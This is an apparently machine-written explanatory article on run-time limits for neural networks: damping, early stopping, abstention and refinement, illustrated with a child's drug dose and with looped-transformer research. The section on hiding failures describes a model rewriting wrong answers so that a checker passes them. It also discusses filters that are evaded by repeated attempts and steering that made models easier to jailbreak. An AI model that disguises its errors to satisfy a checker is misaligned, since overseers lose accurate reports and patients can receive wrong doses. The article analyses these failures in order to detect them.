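# Limiting a neural network while it runs: damping, early stopping, abstention and refinement

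## What can be changed while a model is running

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training sets the weights, and they no longer change at inference time, when people use the network. An operator can still limit the network then. Damping shrinks the changes that the network makes to its own internal state. Early stopping cuts its computation short. Abstention withholds its answer and passes the case to someone or something else. Refinement sends the answer back to the network for a limited number of revisions. These methods all aim to reduce failures, but any of them can also hide a failure by removing its visible symptom and leaving the error in place.

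Suppose a nurse asks a language model how much of a drug to give a child who weighs 20 kg. The labeled dose is 15 mg per kilogram, up to a maximum single dose of 250 mg. The child's weight gives a dose of 300 mg, which is over the maximum, so the right answer is 250 mg.

### How a transformer writes an answer

Most current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of many similar layers. Before the model runs, a separate program splits the nurse's question into tokens, the entries of a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token, while the program splits rarer words into several. In the vocabulary used by Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a course on language processing, "undoubtedly" is a single token despite its length, while "beeaaaach" takes several.

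The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it up through the layers. A model has from 12 to 96 or more of these layers, also called blocks (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Within each block, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "dose" can come to reflect that the patient is a child. A feedforward step then processes each token's vector separately. The numbers the network computes along the way, called activations, differ with every input, while the weights stay the same.

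Both steps add to the vector they receive rather than replace it. If h is the vector before a step and u(h) is the update the step computes, the vector afterwards is h + u(h). This running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all previous layers. The paper also calls it a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information only through it. It may have a few hundred dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Whatever a layer writes into the stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it, so a change at one layer can reach every later layer. This makes the stream a convenient place to intervene.

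The component at the top of the stack converts the vector into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The system picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The model therefore conditions on its own earlier output as well as on the prompt, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in a later draft of the textbook. Suppose the correct dose is 250, the answer so far reads "The dose is", and each candidate number is a single token. The model might give "300" a probability of 0.5 and "250" a probability of 0.4. If the system picks "300", the model generates the rest of the answer from a text that contains the wrong dose.

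### Reasoning traces and looped models

A fixed stack of layers limits how much processing a model can do on any one token. Developers get around this limit in two ways, which differ in what an operator can observe and cut short.

One way is to have the model write out intermediate work before its final answer. In a reasoning model, this text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* compares it to a scratchpad, where the model writes an intermediate result and then runs again with that result as part of its input. In the dosing case, the model might use the trace to multiply 15 by 20, recall the ceiling, and compare the two numbers. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, treat the trace and the answer as separate outputs, so researchers can ask what the model would have answered from only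 the first part of its trace. Long traces take more time and money to produce, but people and monitoring programs can read them.

The other way is to apply the same layers repeatedly. A looped model feeds the output of a block of layers back into that block, without producing text between passes. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) writes the rule as hᵣ = f(hᵣ₋₁), where f is the shared block, hᵣ is the internal state after pass r, and r runs from 1 to a chosen number of loops R. Many designs put ordinary layers before and after the loop. With p layers before the loop, k layers inside it, d repetitions and l layers after it, the model stores weights for p + k + l layers but computes through p + kd + l of them. *LoopCD* (2026) works mainly with Huginn, an openly described looped model with 2 layers before the loop, a block of 4 that repeats 32 times, and 2 layers after it. Huginn therefore stores weights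 for 8 layers and computes through 132.

According to *LoopCoder-v2*, R loops multiply the running time by R, because each pass must wait for the one before. In a standard implementation, the memory for stored attention data grows by the same factor. The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory* reports on a small German research model in which up to three repetitions per layer raised mathematics scores by 22 percent but barely helped with questions of everyday knowledge, where further repetitions slightly lowered performance. An operator can sometimes choose the number of loops after training. Huginn's developers prepared it for this by varying the number at random between 1 and 64 during training, as The Decoder's *Huginn* explains.

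Looping has since moved beyond small research models. The Chinese company Z.ai built GLM-5.4 from an existing model of 750 billion parameters by running a block of 28 layers twice (kv.by, *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4*). Astral Codex Ten also treats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a looped model, although Raschka (2026) still referred to rumours about its architecture in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, written the week after its release. Astral Codex Ten discusses the worry that nobody can read a vector of thousands of numbers as they would read a trace. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that Astra's computation is less than twice as deep as GPT-4's. If so, the loop adds no more unreadable computation than a moderately taller stack of ordinary layers would.

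### Trigger, action, bound and fallback

*Steer2Adapt* (2026) provides a notation for changing a model at inference time. A model f with fixed weights θ takes an input x and a control signal φ from a set Φ of possible signals, and outputs f(x; φ). The signal can be as simple as a vector δ added to the activations h at one layer, so that h becomes h + δ. An intervention is bounded if Φ has a stated limit, such as a maximum length for δ.

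The notation leaves out when the intervention applies and what happens if the model gives no answer. A fuller description has four parts:

- The **trigger** is the signal and threshold that determine whether the intervention applies.
- The **action** is the change itself.
- The **bound** is the stated limit on the action.
- The **fallback** is what happens in place of the model's answer: a refusal, a referral to a human, or a call to another model.

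Published systems can be described as a trigger and an action, though their own terms may differ. Nguyen and colleagues divide an early-stopping method into a checkpoint where the trace is examined, a verifier that estimates whether the trace is already sufficient, a rule that turns the estimate into a decision, and an intervention that ends the trace. The first three make up the trigger, and the intervention is the action. In *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026), which studies looped models, the loop halts when a measure of convergence falls below a set tolerance. *Answer Engineering* (2026) describes a program that monitors the text as the model writes it and, when one of its rules is triggered, edits the text before generation continues. In *ERGO* (2025), the trigger is a rise in entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and the action is to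 rewrite the user's prompt rather than the model's output.

Some of the four parts can be trivial. A damping factor that applies to every input has a trigger that always fires, and a system that always returns an answer has no fallback. The bound needs more care, because limiting one quantity may leave another unlimited. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) allows at most eight internal variables to change in its multiple-choice and refusal experiments but sets no separate limit there on the strength of the change, so large changes to those variables can still alter the model's behavior substantially.

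### Four kinds of bound

Damping, early stopping, abstention and refinement differ in the quantity that the bound restricts.

| Intervention | What the bound restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Damping | Size of the internal change | Each update has half its usual size |
| Early stopping | Length of the computation | At most 2,000 tokens of reasoning, or 8 loops |
| Abstention | Set of allowed outputs | A dose that has passed a check, or a referral |
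| Refinement | Number of rounds | At most two revisions |

**Damping** would act while the model processes the nurse's question, before any number appears on the screen. In a looped model, the state might swing between favouring 300 mg after one pass and 250 mg after the next. Damping with a factor η between 0 and 1 replaces the usual new state with old state + η × (proposed state − old state). At η = 0.5, each pass moves the state half as far as the proposed update would, and the swings may die down. The formula doesn't favour 250 over 300, so the state can still settle on the wrong dose. An operator can also shrink an update or an activation in an ordinary transformer. A related method, activation capping, keeps an activation's component along one chosen direction above or below a threshold τ, and leaves the activation unchanged if it is already within that limit.

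**Early stopping** cuts short the trace or the loop. If a program ends the trace right after the multiplication, the model will probably answer 300 mg. If the program waits until the ceiling appears in the trace, the model can answer 250 mg without making the nurse wait for pages of redundant checking.

**Abstention** happens after the model finishes an answer and before the nurse sees it. Suppose the system asks the model five times and gets 300 mg three times and 250 mg twice. A rule that requires all five to agree would withhold the answer and refer the question to a pharmacist as the fallback. This keeps a wrong dose off the screen, but the rule would also withhold a right one if a single sample disagreed, and it fails if the model repeats the same mistake five times.

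**Refinement** sends the draft back to the model, perhaps with a request to check it against the label. The limit on rounds stops this from continuing indefinitely. The result depends heavily on whether the model receives new information. A verifier is a test, program, model or person that judges whether an answer is good. It might report that 300 mg exceeds the ceiling, which gives the model a specific error to correct. A request that only tells the model to try again adds no such information, and might lead it to change a correct 250 mg to 300 mg.

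A hospital could combine all of these in one system, but the order would matter. A pharmacist who receives only the cases that remain after two revisions will see fewer obvious errors and perhaps more plausible ones.

### Retraining, prompting and a misleading name

Retraining changes the weights θ, which affects every later input until someone trains the model again or restores the old weights. An inference-time intervention leaves θ unchanged and lasts only while the operator keeps it on.

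Prompting is more closely related to run-time intervention. Jurafsky and Martin note that a prompt changes the context and the activations but not the weights, which is also true of many run-time interventions. However, a plain prompt doesn't enforce a limit. A model told to "think briefly" may still produce 10,000 tokens, while a program that ends the trace at 2,000 tokens works whether or not the model complies. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because refinement sends the model another prompt and *ERGO* rewrites prompts by rule. Both belong with run-time interventions because a program outside the model controls when the new prompt arrives and, in refinement, how often.

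Early stopping of training is a different procedure from early stopping of a running model. During training, engineers often measure the error on examples they have held back and end the training when that error stops falling, to keep the network from fitting accidental features of its training data. The procedure determines the finished model's weights and is over before anyone asks the model a question.

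### Why operators want them, and what they need first

The main advantage of changing a model while it runs is convenience. A hospital that discovers a dosing error on Monday can add a rule by Tuesday, without collecting a training set or paying for a training run. *CausalDetox* (2026) presents inference-time methods as a lightweight alternative to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) concludes from earlier work that mechanisms operating only during inference can materially alter a frozen model's behaviour. That paper is concerned with steering that operators do not disclose, which the same convenience makes easier.

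Operators can also reverse these interventions. Switching off a damping factor restores the original model immediately, but in a conversation already under way, the text the model wrote under damping remains part of its input. Damping requires access to the model's activations, which customers who rent a model over the internet usually lack. Abstention and refinement can work with only the model's answers.

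Changing a model's behaviour without retraining can still require data. To set the threshold for activation capping, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, analysed 912,000 responses for each model and compared several candidate thresholds. They also had to search for the layers at which to apply the cap, and chose 8 of 64 in one model and 16 of 80 in another. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* uses far less data, with 24 questions per run in its multiple-choice experiment, but still fits the strength of its intervention on a training split.

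Early-stopping methods vary in the same way. Some of those that Nguyen and colleagues tested use a probe, a small classifier that must first be trained to recognise from the model's activations when it is ready to answer. Others use statistics such as entropy and need no training, but their settings still suit some tasks better than others. When Nguyen and colleagues moved from mathematics to programming, they allowed five times as many tokens for the methods' trial answers and adjusted the score thresholds, because the opening tokens of a program are mostly boilerplate and it is hard to tell from them whether the program will work. A hospital would face a similar problem if it tuned its threshold on questions about adults. Adult doses may rarely come near the point where a ceiling matters for a child, so a threshold that worked well on those questions could let the 300 mg through.

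## The difference between preventing a failure and hiding it

A program that keeps 300 mg off the nurse's screen may or may not have prevented a failure, depending on whether the child then gets the right dose, no dose for several hours, or the same 300 mg some other way.

Saltzer and Kaashoek's *Principles of Computer System Design* (2009) distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. A fault is an underlying defect, which may never cause trouble. An error is a wrong value that the defect produces. A failure occurs when a component doesn't deliver the intended result at its interface, the point where something else relies on it. In the dosing case, the fault is whatever in the model's weights makes it likely to leave out the ceiling. The error is the 300 in the draft, and the failure is the wrong dose reaching the nurse.

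Run-time interventions don't change the weights, so the fault stays, but they can stop it from causing failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) calls this fault tolerance and distinguishes it from fault removal. An intervention **prevents** a failure if the wrong result no longer reaches anyone who would rely on it. It **hides** a failure if the reported measure improves while the wrong result still reaches someone or a similar harm occurs elsewhere. Maintenance engineers use "hidden failure" in a related sense, for a failure that operating staff don't notice because the system as a whole keeps running (Efficient Plant, *Understanding Hidden Failures in RCM Analyses*, 2003).

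### Five things that can happen to an answer

An evaluator has to follow individual cases to tell whether a limit prevented a failure or hid it. A reported error here is a wrong answer that the system gave and a checker flagged.

| Change | What happens to the case | Reported errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | The intervention repairs the answer | Fall |
| Right to wrong | The intervention spoils the answer | Rise, if the checker catches it |
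| Wrong to withheld | The fallback takes over from a bad answer | Fall |
| Right to withheld | The fallback takes over from a good answer | Stay the same |
| Wrong but no longer detected | The wrong answer still goes out, and the checker passes it | Fall |

Three of these changes lower the error count, but only a repair gives the user a right answer they didn't have before. Withholding a right answer does not change the error count.

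A net fall in errors can also hide new ones. A fall of 240 errors might mean 240 repairs, or 300 repairs and 60 new errors. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) tracks recovery and regression separately as a model revises its answers, which gives more information than a single accuracy figure. Safety equipment can also cause damage. Saltzer and Kaashoek describe a routine test of a backup generator at MIT in 2004 that caused a power surge, set a surge protector smoldering and ended with an emergency shutdown of the computer room.

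The last row of the table is the most worrying because nobody knows which cases to look at. Safety engineers also treat detection separately from danger. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Typology of failure rates*, the IEC 61508 standard classifies failures first as dangerous or safe, and then by whether tests or operators detect them.

### Three systems with 30 reported errors

Imagine a model that answers 1,000 dosing questions and gets 730 right. A checker flags all 270 wrong answers. Three hospitals each add a different intervention, and each then reports 30 errors. The first intervention corrects 240 of the wrong answers. The second withholds those 240, along with 160 right ones. The third rewrites the 240 so that the checker passes them, although the doses are still wrong.

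| Intervention | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Answers withheld | Reported errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 730 | 270 | 0 | 270 |
| Repairs 240 | 970 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Withholds 400 | 570 | 30 | 400 (240 wrong, 160 right) | 30 |
| Disguises 240 | 730 | 270 | 0 | 30 |

Repair is the best of these. Withholding answers raises selective accuracy, the share of given answers that are right, from 73 to 95 percent, but it cuts coverage, the share of questions answered, to 60 percent. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to the 400 unanswered questions.

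Disguising the errors leaves the hospital worse off than no intervention, because staff now know of only 30 answers to correct instead of 270. This can happen without anyone intending it, for instance when a model rewrites its answers to satisfy a judge. The checker passes 970 answers and flags 30 whether the errors were repaired or disguised, so someone has to examine the passed answers by a different method. This needn't take long. If a pharmacist works through ten of them chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one disguised error is about 94 percent.

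### What "bad outputs fell" leaves out

People often argue that bad outputs fell, so the system is safer. The argument needs four premises:

1. The measure captures the failure.
2. The failure has not moved to another channel or to the fallback.
3. The system loses fewer good outputs than the bad ones it prevents.
4. The trigger works on the inputs that people send in actual use.

A measure can miss the failure for trivial reasons. Suppose the checker flags any number above 250, and after an update the model gives doses in grams. "0.3 g" passes, reported errors drop to zero, and the child still gets 300 mg. Something similar happened with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains that the ion chambers, the sensors that measured the dose, became saturated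 under the intense beam and indicated a low dose. The patients' reactions were the only real sign of how serious the problem was.

A failure can also move to another output. The chat window might show 250 mg while the order that the model files with the pharmacy is still for 300 mg. A failure can also move to the fallback. If the nurses take the 400 withheld questions to a free chatbot on their phones, and the chatbot gets 240 of them wrong, the wards are back to 270 wrong answers, though the hospital would still count only 30.

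The premise about lost outputs prevents a system from getting a perfect score by refusing every question. In the example, that would lose 730 right answers to prevent 270 wrong ones. Withholding 400 answers passes this test because it prevents 240 wrong answers and loses 160 right ones. However, the comparison assumes that losing a right answer does as much harm as giving a wrong one. If the drug stops seizures, and waiting for a pharmacist does twice as much harm as a somewhat high dose, the delays to those 160 patients alone do more harm than the 240 wrong answers would have done.

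Triggers tend to fail on inputs their designers didn't anticipate. A rule that looks for the word "child" may catch every question in the test set and then miss a nurse who types "pt 6y, 20 kg". Saltzer and Kaashoek give the example of Telehouse, a building in East London that housed equipment for about 100 telecommunications and financial customers. It had two independent connections to the power grid, a room full of batteries and two diesel generators. In May 1997 someone pulled the wrong switch, and all the computers lost power. The backup systems never started because they were built to respond to a loss of outside power, and the sensors correctly detected that the outside supply was intact.

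An intervention can fail in the same way even without a trigger. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations, as a way to reduce overrefusal, the rejection of harmless requests. All the methods they tried reduced it, and the models kept their general abilities and still refused harmful queries, so they passed the usual checks. But the steered models were substantially more vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. This result counts against the second premise as well as the fourth, because steering reduced one kind of failure but increased another.

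### When blocking the output is enough

A defender of run-time limits could still say that a model's tendencies don't matter if its harmful answers never reach anyone. If a model drafts instructions for making a poison and a filter withholds them, the draft harms no one, even if the model would write it again. This argument seems right, though incomplete, since nearly all reliable machinery contains parts that would cause harm if nothing restrained them.

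Philosophers call a similar case masking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a fragile glass inside protective packing. On one view, the glass is still disposed to break when struck, and the packing blocks the process that would lead to breaking. Choi and Gundersen hold instead that the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without its packing. The same dispute could arise over whether a model with a filter still has a harmful tendency. But both sides agree that the glass would break if someone removed the packing and struck it, which is what matters to an operator.

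The Therac-25's predecessor, the Therac-20, had the same software error, but independent hardware circuits kept the beam off when the error occurred. Leveson and Turner report that at a University of Chicago center, fuses and breakers tripped as often as three times a week when new students used the machine, and then the problem disappeared for months. This was a nuisance but did not endanger patients. The manufacturer reused software routines from the Therac-20 in the Therac-25, which relied largely on software for its safety, and there the error played a part in deaths in Tyler, Texas. Only after those accidents did a physicist in Chicago connect the blown fuses to the bug. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the system in which software runs, so software that was safe in one system may not be safe in another. By the same reasoning, a model's clean record in a product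 with a filter is poor evidence that the model is safe in a product without one.

So blocking can be enough, but only with a reliable trigger, a sound fallback and a log of the blocked cases.

How reliable the trigger must be depends on who is sending the requests. If a model drafts 1,000 harmful answers in a million ordinary requests and the filter catches 99 percent of those answers, 10 get through. That may be acceptable for some harms, but it is less reassuring if a user can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of getting past the filter, a user who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The case for blocking is therefore much stronger against accidental errors than against deliberate attacks.

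A fallback that nobody uses is easy to overrate. In June 1999 the US National Archives lost about 43,000 email messages. Saltzer and Kaashoek recount that the agency had a contract for backups, but the contractor had never made them, and the staff hadn't thought to check. When the fallback is a person, there are other weaknesses. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, points out that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour, and that skills deteriorate without practice. A pharmacist who gets one referral a month may be slower and less accurate than one who works out children's doses all day. Bainbridge suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in operator training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

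Logging matters because a block that works well removes the evidence that it is needed. Suppose people start using the model differently, and the number of harmful drafts rises from 1,000 to 10,000 while the filter still catches 99 percent of them. An operator with a log can see the number of withheld answers rise from 990 to 9,900. Without a log, the operator has to notice a rise from 10 to 100 among answers that the filter failed to recognize. Bainbridge warned of this in industrial plants, where automatic controls can compensate for a developing fault until it is beyond control, and concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously." Saltzer and Kaashoek similarly argue that fault-tolerant computer systems usually fail because the number of faults grew unnoticed until it exceeded what the design could handle.

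Their best example comes from Xerox's research center in Palo Alto in the early 1970s. Engineers there built a computer called MAXC with a new, untested type of memory chip, and added circuits to correct the chip's errors. MAXC never reported a memory error, so the designers of the next machine, the Alto, used the same chips without error correction and kept only a simple check to detect errors. The Alto ran well for several months, until a new text editor began to trigger frequent memory failures. The engineers then reexamined MAXC and found that its chips had occasionally failed too. The circuits had been correcting those errors, and the software logged only the ones they couldn't correct.

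## Damping the steps of a repeated computation

A looped model can reach the right answer and then lose it, because any pass may replace a good internal state with a worse one. Damping reduces how much each pass changes the state. It has an exact mathematical form in a looped model, so researchers can prove when it will make the computation settle, but they can't prove that it will settle on the right answer.

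### How extra loops spoil right answers

The problem is older than looped language models. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, trace it to work on recurrent networks, which also apply the same layers repeatedly. These networks could train on small problems and then solve larger ones by running longer, but running too long sometimes turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In 2022 Bansal and colleagues named this overthinking, a word researchers also use when longer written reasoning spoils an answer. Bansal and colleagues addressed it by feeding the original problem back in at every pass and varying the number of passes during training.

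Zhou and colleagues trained a small looped transformer to read the rule table of a simple machine with up to eight states, followed by 32 inputs, and, after 32 loops, to report the machine's final state and output. It was right on every test case at loop 32, but on the same inputs it was right on only 61 percent at loop 33 and 22 percent at loop 64. A small change in training nearly removed the problem. Models trained to answer for a randomly chosen position in the sequence, instead of always the last, were still right on 99.8 percent of cases at loop 64. Extra loops don't have to make answers wrong, but an operator who runs a model for more loops than it had in training can't assume that its answers will stay correct.

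Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, followed individual puzzles after a model had solved them. They ran TRM, a looped model with 7 million parameters, on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles. The model's accuracy peaked at 62.2 percent after 468 layers of computation and fell to 58.1 percent after 1,872, a net loss of about 4 points. But among a set of puzzles it had solved early, it lost 19.7 percent of the solutions within 36 further updates. The net loss is smaller presumably because the model was also solving new puzzles.

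The decline can begin well before the answer changes. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers on questions that require chaining several facts, and measured how strongly each model favored the right answer over the highest-scoring wrong answer. This margin rose with each pass, peaked, and then fell steadily, on both easy and hard questions. Feeding the question back in at every pass did not stop this decline in their setting.

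### The damped iteration

If z is the loop's state and f is the block it repeats, the ordinary rule is z ← f(z), and the damped version is

z ← ηf(z) + (1−η)z,

where the damping factor η is above 0 and at most 1, and η = 1 gives back the original rule.

A fixed point is a state z that the block leaves unchanged, so that f(z) = z. Damping doesn't add or remove fixed points. The damped rule moves the state by η(f(z) − z) on each pass, and since η isn't zero, the move is zero exactly when f(z) = z. Damping can, however, change whether the loop reaches a given fixed point.

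Whether repeatedly applying f to a state z settles at a fixed point depends on what happens to small errors. Close to a fixed point, each pass multiplies the state's displacement from it by the Jacobian, a matrix that records how each component of f(z) responds to a small change in each component of z. Along certain directions, this multiplies the displacement by a single number, an eigenvalue λ. If every eigenvalue has a size below 1, small errors die out. Damping moves the state only a fraction η of the way from z to f(z), which replaces each λ with 1 − η + ηλ.

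Suppose λ is −1.2 and the state starts 10 units from the fixed point. Without damping, each pass multiplies the displacement by −1.2, so the state overshoots by more each time, and its displacement goes from 10 to −12, then 14.4, then −17.3. With η = 0.5, the multiplier is 1 − 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the displacement goes from 10 to −1, then 0.1.

With an eigenvalue of 1.1, the state moves away from the fixed point without overshooting, and the distance grows by 10 percent on each pass. Damping changes the multiplier to 1 + 0.1η, which is above 1 for every η between 0 and 1, so smaller steps slow the growth but don't stop it.

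| Eigenvalue λ | Without damping | With η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | Overshoots farther each time | Multiplier −0.1: settles within a few passes |
| 0.5 + 1.2i | Spirals outward (size 1.30) | Spirals slowly inward (size 0.96) |
| 0.9 | Settles | Multiplier 0.95: settles, but takes about twice as long |
| 1.1 | Drifts away | Multiplier 1.05: still drifts away |

The general result appears as a theorem in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*. Suppose f is smooth near a fixed point, and every eigenvalue of the Jacobian there has a real part below 1. Then there is a threshold η₀ such that, for any η between 0 and η₀, the damped loop converges to that fixed point from every starting state close enough to it. The proof also gives the threshold. Each eigenvalue requires

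η < 2(1 − Re λ) / |λ − 1|²,

where Re λ is the real part of λ, and η₀ is the smallest of these limits, or 1 if they are all larger. For λ = −1.2 the limit is 4.4 / 4.84, or about 0.91, so even slight damping is enough. The paper presents the theorem as an application of classical mathematics, not as a new discovery.

The guarantee assumes that a suitable fixed point exists and that the state is already near it. Nothing in the model's training enforces the condition on the eigenvalues.

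### Halting when the state settles

In practice, the program that runs the model does not compute eigenvalues to choose η. The algorithm in *Fixed-Point Reasoners* starts with a large step and shrinks it when progress stalls:

1. Run the block on the current state z to get the proposal f(z). Compute the residual r, which is the largest difference between any component of z and of f(z), divided by the largest component of f(z) in absolute value.
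2. Move the state a fraction η of the way to the proposal.
3. If r is the smallest residual so far, reset a patience counter to P. Otherwise, lower the counter by one.
4. If the counter reaches zero while r is still above the tolerance, multiply η by a number γ just below 1 and reset the counter.
5. Halt when r falls below the tolerance. Also halt if the number of passes reaches a cap, or if η falls below a minimum.

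For Sudoku, the tolerance was 0.1, P was 10, γ was 0.997 and the cap was 35,000 passes. With these settings, the step size η takes about 230 reductions to halve. Shrinking η faster reduces computation but lowers accuracy.

The residual compares the state with the full proposal, not with the damped step. If it used the damped step, shrinking η could make any state look settled. The minimum on η brings back a milder version of this problem, because the program can stop when its steps have become tiny even though the block is still proposing large changes. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* acknowledges that the loop may end at the minimum step or at the cap without meeting the tolerance. The operator receives an answer either way, and so should record which condition ended the loop to distinguish settled answers from unsettled ones.

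Meeting the tolerance doesn't prove that the state is stable either. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) examined a state where this algorithm had halted with a step size of about 0.99. Small displacements in one direction were still growing by about 3 percent per pass. Any step size below 0.966 would have made them shrink, but the residual met the tolerance before the step size got that low.

Other halting rules use the model's output instead of its state. Kohli and colleagues tried stopping when the next-token probabilities barely changed from one pass to the next, but this often stopped the model too early, while its prediction was still uncertain. A rule that also required low entropy, meaning a confident prediction, worked better. Zhou and colleagues found another problem in models that compute a separate answer at each position of a sequence. Freezing each position when its answer first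 became correct reduced accuracy at the end of the sequence from 100 percent to between 4 and 6 percent, because later positions still depended on changes in the frozen ones. Freezing each position four loops later did no harm.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that the states of looped language models often approach a cycle, in which each layer inside the loop has its own fixed point and the state goes through the same series of points on every pass. If a program checked the state only at the end of each pass, the state would appear to have stopped changing.

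### What damping added on puzzles

*Fixed-Point Reasoners* tested FPRM, a looped model with 7 million parameters that uses this algorithm. FPRM solved 94.2 percent of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, compared with a reported 74.7 percent for TRM, a model of the same size. On large mazes, FPRM scored 87.0 percent and TRM scored 85.3. On ARC-AGI, which tests whether a model can infer a rule from a few colored grids, FPRM scored higher than TRM on the first version (47.5 percent to 44.6) but lower on the harder second version (6.2 percent to 7.8).

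These figures can't be credited to damping alone, because FPRM also differs from TRM in how it normalizes and scales its activations. The results also vary between training runs. Over three runs, with a setting that halts sooner, FPRM averaged 80.6 percent on Sudoku and TRM 66.9 percent.

The halting rule adapted the amount of computation to the problem. In one task, the model had to track a series of rearrangements of five objects. FPRM was trained on series of up to 32 steps. On series of 128 steps, it got 98.1 percent right with an average of 120 passes, while the best version of TRM got 91.4 percent right with a fixed 320 passes. On harder Sudoku puzzles, FPRM took longer to settle. Its accuracy on Sudoku stopped improving at about the time the residual stopped falling.

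An appendix to the paper reports results with damping switched on or off separately for training and testing, to isolate its effect. Each figure is the average of three runs on Sudoku-Extreme.

| Damping in training | Damping at test time | Accuracy (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90.25% ± 1.38 |
| Yes | No | 87.16% ± 3.90 |
| No | Yes | 83.77% ± 2.74 |
| No | No | 87.23% ± 2.24 |

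Adding damping to a finished model corresponds to the third row, which has the worst result. Damping lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points in models trained without it. With only three runs per row, the drop could be partly chance, but the experiment gives no sign that damping helps a model that has not trained with it. Damping worked best as part of the model's design, so it is less convenient than a setting an operator can switch on.

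In later work, Li and colleagues built a looped model, InfiLoop, that learns to set its own step size. It computes a new η on every pass from the content of the proposed state. On Sudoku, η averaged about 0.40 while the model was still searching, jumped to 0.91 on the pass that completed the solution, and then settled at 0.56. In the test where TRM lost 19.7 percent of its solutions, InfiLoop lost none. At 24,960 layers of computation it solved 92.7 percent of a sample of puzzles, and FPRM solved 91.6 percent. The learned step seems more selective than a uniform one, because it holds back poor proposals and accepts good ones almost in full, but the model has to learn this in training.

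### A settled state can be a wrong answer

The theorem also holds for fixed points that give wrong answers, because a state can satisfy f(z) = z whether or not its answer is right.

*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found such wrong fixed points in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, another small looped model for puzzles. In one Sudoku case, the state had one correct and one wrong fixed point, with a clear boundary between the regions that led to each. The model got the right answer in one or two steps when it started nearer the correct point, but when it started nearer the wrong one, it stayed there for a long and unpredictable time, sometimes forever. A program that checked only for convergence would have halted at the wrong point and reported success.

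Damping could even make this worse. If, in the dosing example, the state for 300 mg is a fixed point with an eigenvalue of −1.2, the undamped loop can't settle there, and its growing swings might carry it to the state for 250 mg. Damping with η = 0.5 makes the loop settle on 300 mg within a few passes and removes the swings, which were the only visible sign that something was wrong.

Stronger convergence does not mean better answers. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) varied how heavily a looped model weights the original puzzle on each pass. With a very low weight, the loop did not converge. With the weight learned in training, it reached a stable fixed point on 91 percent of puzzles. With a high weight, it converged within a few steps to the same point from any starting state. Judged by residuals alone, this last setting would look best, but the point it reached no longer solved the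 puzzle.

Some tasks require a state that keeps changing instead of settling. *LSTM-UT* (Kavuncu and Hafez, 2026) trained looped transformers to simulate a cellular automaton, a row of cells that changes by a fixed rule at every step. Each pass of the loop had to carry out one step, so a state that stopped changing was wrong. To keep small errors from growing, the paper multiplied the old state by 0.9 on each pass and left the block's update at full size. With this change, models trained on up to 12 steps got more than 99 percent of rows exactly right at step 60. Without it, they got none right. Damping instead shrinks the update and keeps more of the old state, which doesn't suit a simulation because it needs the full update on every pass.

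### Good directions and steps that are too long

A single pass may move the state in a useful direction but too far, even when the loop isn't swinging around a fixed point. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Direction, Wrong Step*, looked for such cases in looped language models. They measured how well the model supported a known correct answer at points along the straight line between the states before and after one pass. Damping with factor η would produce the state a fraction η of the way along this line.

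For mathematics problems, their measure of support is the average log probability that the model gives to each token of a reference solution, when it receives all the earlier tokens of that solution as input. For multiple-choice questions, it is the log probability of the correct option. The gain from a step of size η is approximately

gain(η) ≈ Aη + Qη².

Here A is the slope at the start of the step, and Q is half the curvature there. If A is positive but the full step lowers support, Guo and colleagues call the update a finite-step failure.

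If A = 0.4 and Q = −0.6, the full step changes support by 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which multiplies the typical probability of a correct token by about 0.82. A quarter step raises support by 0.1 − 0.0375 = 0.0625, which multiplies that probability by about 1.06. The best step size is −A/(2Q), or one third of the full step, which raises support by about 0.067. Steps larger than two thirds of the full step reduce support.

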